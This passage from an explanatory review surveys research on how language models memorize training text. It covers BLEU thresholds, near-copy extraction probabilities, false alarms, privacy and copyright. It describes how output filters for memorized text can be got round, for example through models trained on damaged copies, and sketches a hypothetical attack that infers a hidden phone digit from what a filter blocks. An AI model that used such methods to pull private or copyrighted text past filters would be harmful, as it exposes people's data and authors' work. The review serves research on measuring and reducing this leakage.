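He et al. add that their guarantee does not certify that an output is legal, and that it depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted text. Staying close to the safe model also does not protect any names and addresses it has memorized from openly licensed text.

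## What should count as memorized when the copy is not exact

To include inexact copies, Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as memorized if its BLEU score against the real text was above 0.75. They had applied the same rule to GPT-3 and PaLM, and they presented it as a working definition with known faults.

### The BLEU threshold

Ippolito and colleagues reran the 50-token test with this rule and no filter. In the worst case, they counted twice as many memorized passages as with exact matching, so a filter that withheld only exact 50-token copies would have let half of them through.

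The paper prints three outputs that scored just above the threshold, and most readers would call all of them copies. In the lyrics of "Moves Like Jagger" (0.79), the model wrote "need to try" instead of "even try" and made a few other small changes. In a speech about nostalgia (0.79), it dropped the word "Sweetheart" and some quotation marks. In a legal text about copyright (0.76), it left out a definition in parentheses.

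The paper is not consistent about how far to trust the threshold. The main text warns that it may count both too much and too little, that a human judge might not agree with every case, and that a filter based on it could block a lot of innocent text. The appendix is more confident. It reports that every example the researchers read above 0.75 was unambiguous, that some below it were memorized too, and that the count is therefore a reliable lower bound. (It also says that they set the threshold high to avoid false negatives, but a high threshold avoids false positives, which is presumably what they meant.)

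The warning seems the better guide for anyone building a filter. In the 50-token test, the researchers compared each output only with the true continuation of its prompt, so a high score was unlikely to be a coincidence. A filter would have to compare each output with the whole training set, where chance similarities are much more common.

Ippolito and colleagues also see problems that a better threshold would not solve. As with Copilot's filter, nobody can list every disguise in advance, so they expect new disguises to follow each fix. In 2021, Lee and colleagues had proposed counting outputs as memorized if they fell within a set edit distance of the original. That test could miss a speech copied in capital letters, which differs from the original in nearly every character but is still easy to recognize.

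The right standard also depends on the material. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change how it works, while changing one digit in a constant can break it. The same two changes would matter very differently in a novel. BLEU also counts words, which is awkward for languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between them. Ippolito and colleagues point out that research on images already accepts inexact copies, and that one study counted a reconstructed image as a success if a person could identify it. People could judge text the same way, but they couldn't check every output of a widely used model.

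### Adding up the probability of near-copies

The BLEU rule gives a yes or no for a single output. In their March 2026 paper on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues instead calculate how likely a model is to produce any near-copy at all. For a prompt p and a true continuation x, they add up the probabilities of all continuations y that are close enough to x:

P(near-copy of x | p) = Σ Pr(y | p), over every y with Lev(y, x) ≤ ε

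Here Lev is the Levenshtein distance, counted in tokens, and ε is the maximum number of edits. With ε = 0, only an exact copy counts as memorized.

For their passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text has a probability of 0.1431. Adding the two near-copies described earlier brings the total to 0.1431 + 0.1477 + 0.0671 = 0.3579. Counting everything found within five token edits brings it to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. A single prompt would produce the exact passage about one time in seven, and something within five token edits of it about seven times in ten.

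Both totals are lower bounds, because there are far too many possible near-copies to check. Sampling is a slow way to estimate the total. If the true total is 0.001, the lowest Cooper and colleagues count as extraction, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples. They instead use a search that takes about as much computation as 20 samples. At each step, the search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. After 50 tokens, it adds up the probabilities of the results that are close enough to the true text.

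This search is practical because few passages can reach a probability of 0.001. A 50-token passage can do so only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001, so the passage can contain at most nine such tokens.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from those data. The table shows the share of passages they could extract.

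| Way of testing | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, in the top left, finds less than a quarter as much memorization as the broadest test. Allowing near-copies and allowing for random sampling increase the amount found by about the same amount. The percentages are small because most Wikipedia articles are not heavily repeated in training data, unlike the passages that Ippolito and colleagues tested.

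The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that were extractable only as near-copies. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had zero probability when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it could never have come out under that setting. Many of the differences were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, some of these near-copies could be exact copies of another edition, and a filter that listed every edition would catch them.

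The method is more precise than a BLEU threshold, but it still measures distance between strings. With a limit of five edits in 50 tokens, a passage with every tenth word replaced still counts as memorized, if each word is one token. A translation does not count, and neither does a copy in capital letters, because capitalizing the text changes almost all of its tokens.

### Predictable text that looks memorized

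Looser matching increases the risk of counting text that a model could have written without having seen it. In their July 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues measure this risk with the matched comparison described earlier, which uses Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training data ends.

To turn this into a rule, they rank the unseen passages by the probability the model gives them. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher than the fifth-highest among the unseen ones. The rule also handles prompts that ask a model to repeat a text. When given such prompts, an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones, so repeating a passage on request is not evidence that the model memorized it.

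The threshold depends heavily on the length of the ending. For ten-token endings, a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized. For 50-token endings, about 0.000009 is enough, because unseen text rarely reaches even that probability. After subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper and colleagues count 2.64% of the 50-token endings as memorized but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones, even though the model reproduced ten-token endings about ten times as often.

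About 24% of the apparent ten-token memorization was predictable text. That share may be somewhat too high, because some of the entries assumed to be unseen reused older text from the training data.

Cooper and colleagues did not test output filters, but their result suggests that a filter on ten-token runs, such as MemFree, blocks a fair amount of text that the model has not memorized. The 24% doesn't apply directly to MemFree, which ran on smaller models and blocks only runs that recur in the training data. Still, a ten-token filter can block common phrases while letting near-copies through.

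A false alarm in a filter reduces usefulness somewhat, while one in a measurement overstates how much a model leaks. False alarms seem rare for near-copies of 50 tokens. When Cooper and colleagues tested 5,000 unseen Wikipedia passages in their March paper, the extraction rate stayed close to zero even with five edits allowed. Allowing five edits in a ten-token passage would make false alarms more likely, because half the text could change.

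### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, raise a different challenge in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave each one the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded which documents it continued exactly for another 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

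After researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. After they deleted every stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for the sources of a few randomly chosen passages from those that remained, and found near-duplicates for every one. With the stricter deletion, a larger share of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively arrived at a passage by itself.

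In their July paper, Cooper and colleagues object to the idea that such results make extraction unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that a near-duplicate of a training passage is in effect training data, so a model that completes the passage has memorized it. This seems right, but it conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' paper than it appears to. Liu and colleagues were criticizing the practice of deciding what is in a training set by looking for shared runs of tokens, and they too described many of the remaining passages as being in the data under a looser definition. The two papers mostly agree about what happened in the experiment. The title of the 2025 paper suggests a stronger claim than its results support.

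Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately exploit the gap. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a *New York Times* article and a tweet, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens with random ones or capitalizing letters. They then trained existing models on these copies. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the tweet word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

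This creates a problem for filters, one that Ippolito and colleagues did not test. If the training data contain only damaged versions of a text, a filter built from those data may not list the original, so it could let an exact copy through. Ordinary training data are rarely like this, but a milder case seems plausible. Suppose a company deletes a document on request, retrains its model and rebuilds its filter, but overlooks some near-duplicates. A filter that checks for 50-token matches could then miss the deleted document, but one that checks for ten-token matches would probably catch much of it, because near-duplicates tend to share many short runs of text.

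### Does a near-copy disclose as much?

The argument against exact-match filters assumes that near-copies disclose the same information as exact copies. The measures above do not test this assumption, because they only compare strings.

A phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person, but it can still reveal a lot. Someone who knows that exactly one digit of a seven-digit number is wrong has only 7 × 9 = 63 numbers left to try, out of ten million. A filter could even help them. If it blocks only the correct last digit, and the model writes one digit per token, repeated sampling may produce every last digit except the correct one, and the attacker could then infer the missing digit. This attack is hypothetical and requires the attacker to suspect a filter, whereas a casual user who sees one wrong number learns very little.

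Any filter that matches strings has more trouble with a diagnosis. Suppose the training data contain the invented sentence "Anna Weber tested positive for hepatitis C in March", and a model writes "Since spring, doctors have been treating Anna Weber for hepatitis C". The second sentence reveals the same illness, but the BLEU score is practically zero because the two share no run of four words. Changing "positive" to "negative" in the original reverses the result, yet the BLEU score is still about 0.60. The changed sentence is false, but it still reveals that she took the test.

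There is less evidence that models leak private facts in this way than that they produce near-copies. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, cite a study of models trained on clinical notes. More than 4% of the generated sentences that contained a patient's name also named a condition the patient had. A matched comparison is needed to interpret that figure too, because a model will sometimes name a common condition correctly by chance. The experiments by Ippolito and colleagues, which involved typos, changed capitals and renamed variables, don't settle the question either.

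Memorization can also be harmless. A model that recites a famous speech has memorized it by any definition, and a near-copy reveals as much as an exact copy, but none of the speech is private. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not distinguish harmful memorization from harmless cases such as quoting a presidential speech.

Brown and colleagues argue that privacy depends on who shares what with whom, and under what expectations. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether information is private depends on the setting in which people shared it. Comparing strings cannot distinguish a private person's phone number, which is sensitive, from a company's, which is harmless. Nor can it show that a developer who posted a name, address and phone number on GitHub as contact details may not have expected them to appear anywhere else.

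They also show why it's hard to say where a secret begins and ends. In one example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob asks who will get custody of the children. His question reveals the divorce without mentioning it. Even a phone number or an email address can appear with its digits or symbols spelled out as words.

Repetition is also a poor guide to whether text is private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing anything. A training set containing their emails would have included the same secrets many times in different wordings. Deduplication would not have removed those secrets, and a list of repeated ten-token runs might have missed them. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use. That is a much stricter requirement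 than better filtering, and it would rule out a lot of the text on the web.

### Copyright is a separate question

Copyright law gives different answers in these cases because it protects an author's expression, not the facts. A paraphrased diagnosis can therefore violate someone's privacy without infringing copyright, while a famous speech may be under copyright even if it contains nothing private.

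A near-copy can infringe copyright even though it is not identical to the original. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and they quote a 1947 ruling that infringement includes copies altered to disguise the copying. In their view, the near-verbatim outputs that researchers have extracted from models are similar enough to infringe. This view does not favor the AI companies that Lemley formerly represented in some of the lawsuits they discuss. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced.

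The Munich court also found that the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics, while a British court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if people can extract the work easily. If a model does contain a copy, making or downloading the model could infringe copyright unless fair use applies, even if the model never outputs the work. An output filter would not change this, because it leaves the copy in the model.

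Measuring the probability of near-copies ignores meaning. It is still useful for copyright, because similar wording is a large part of what courts consider, but it can miss the most important disclosures of private information.

### What exact matching is still good for

Ippolito and colleagues still recommend exact matching as an efficient test for "obvious and undeniable memorization". That description fits a match of 50 tokens much better than a match of ten.
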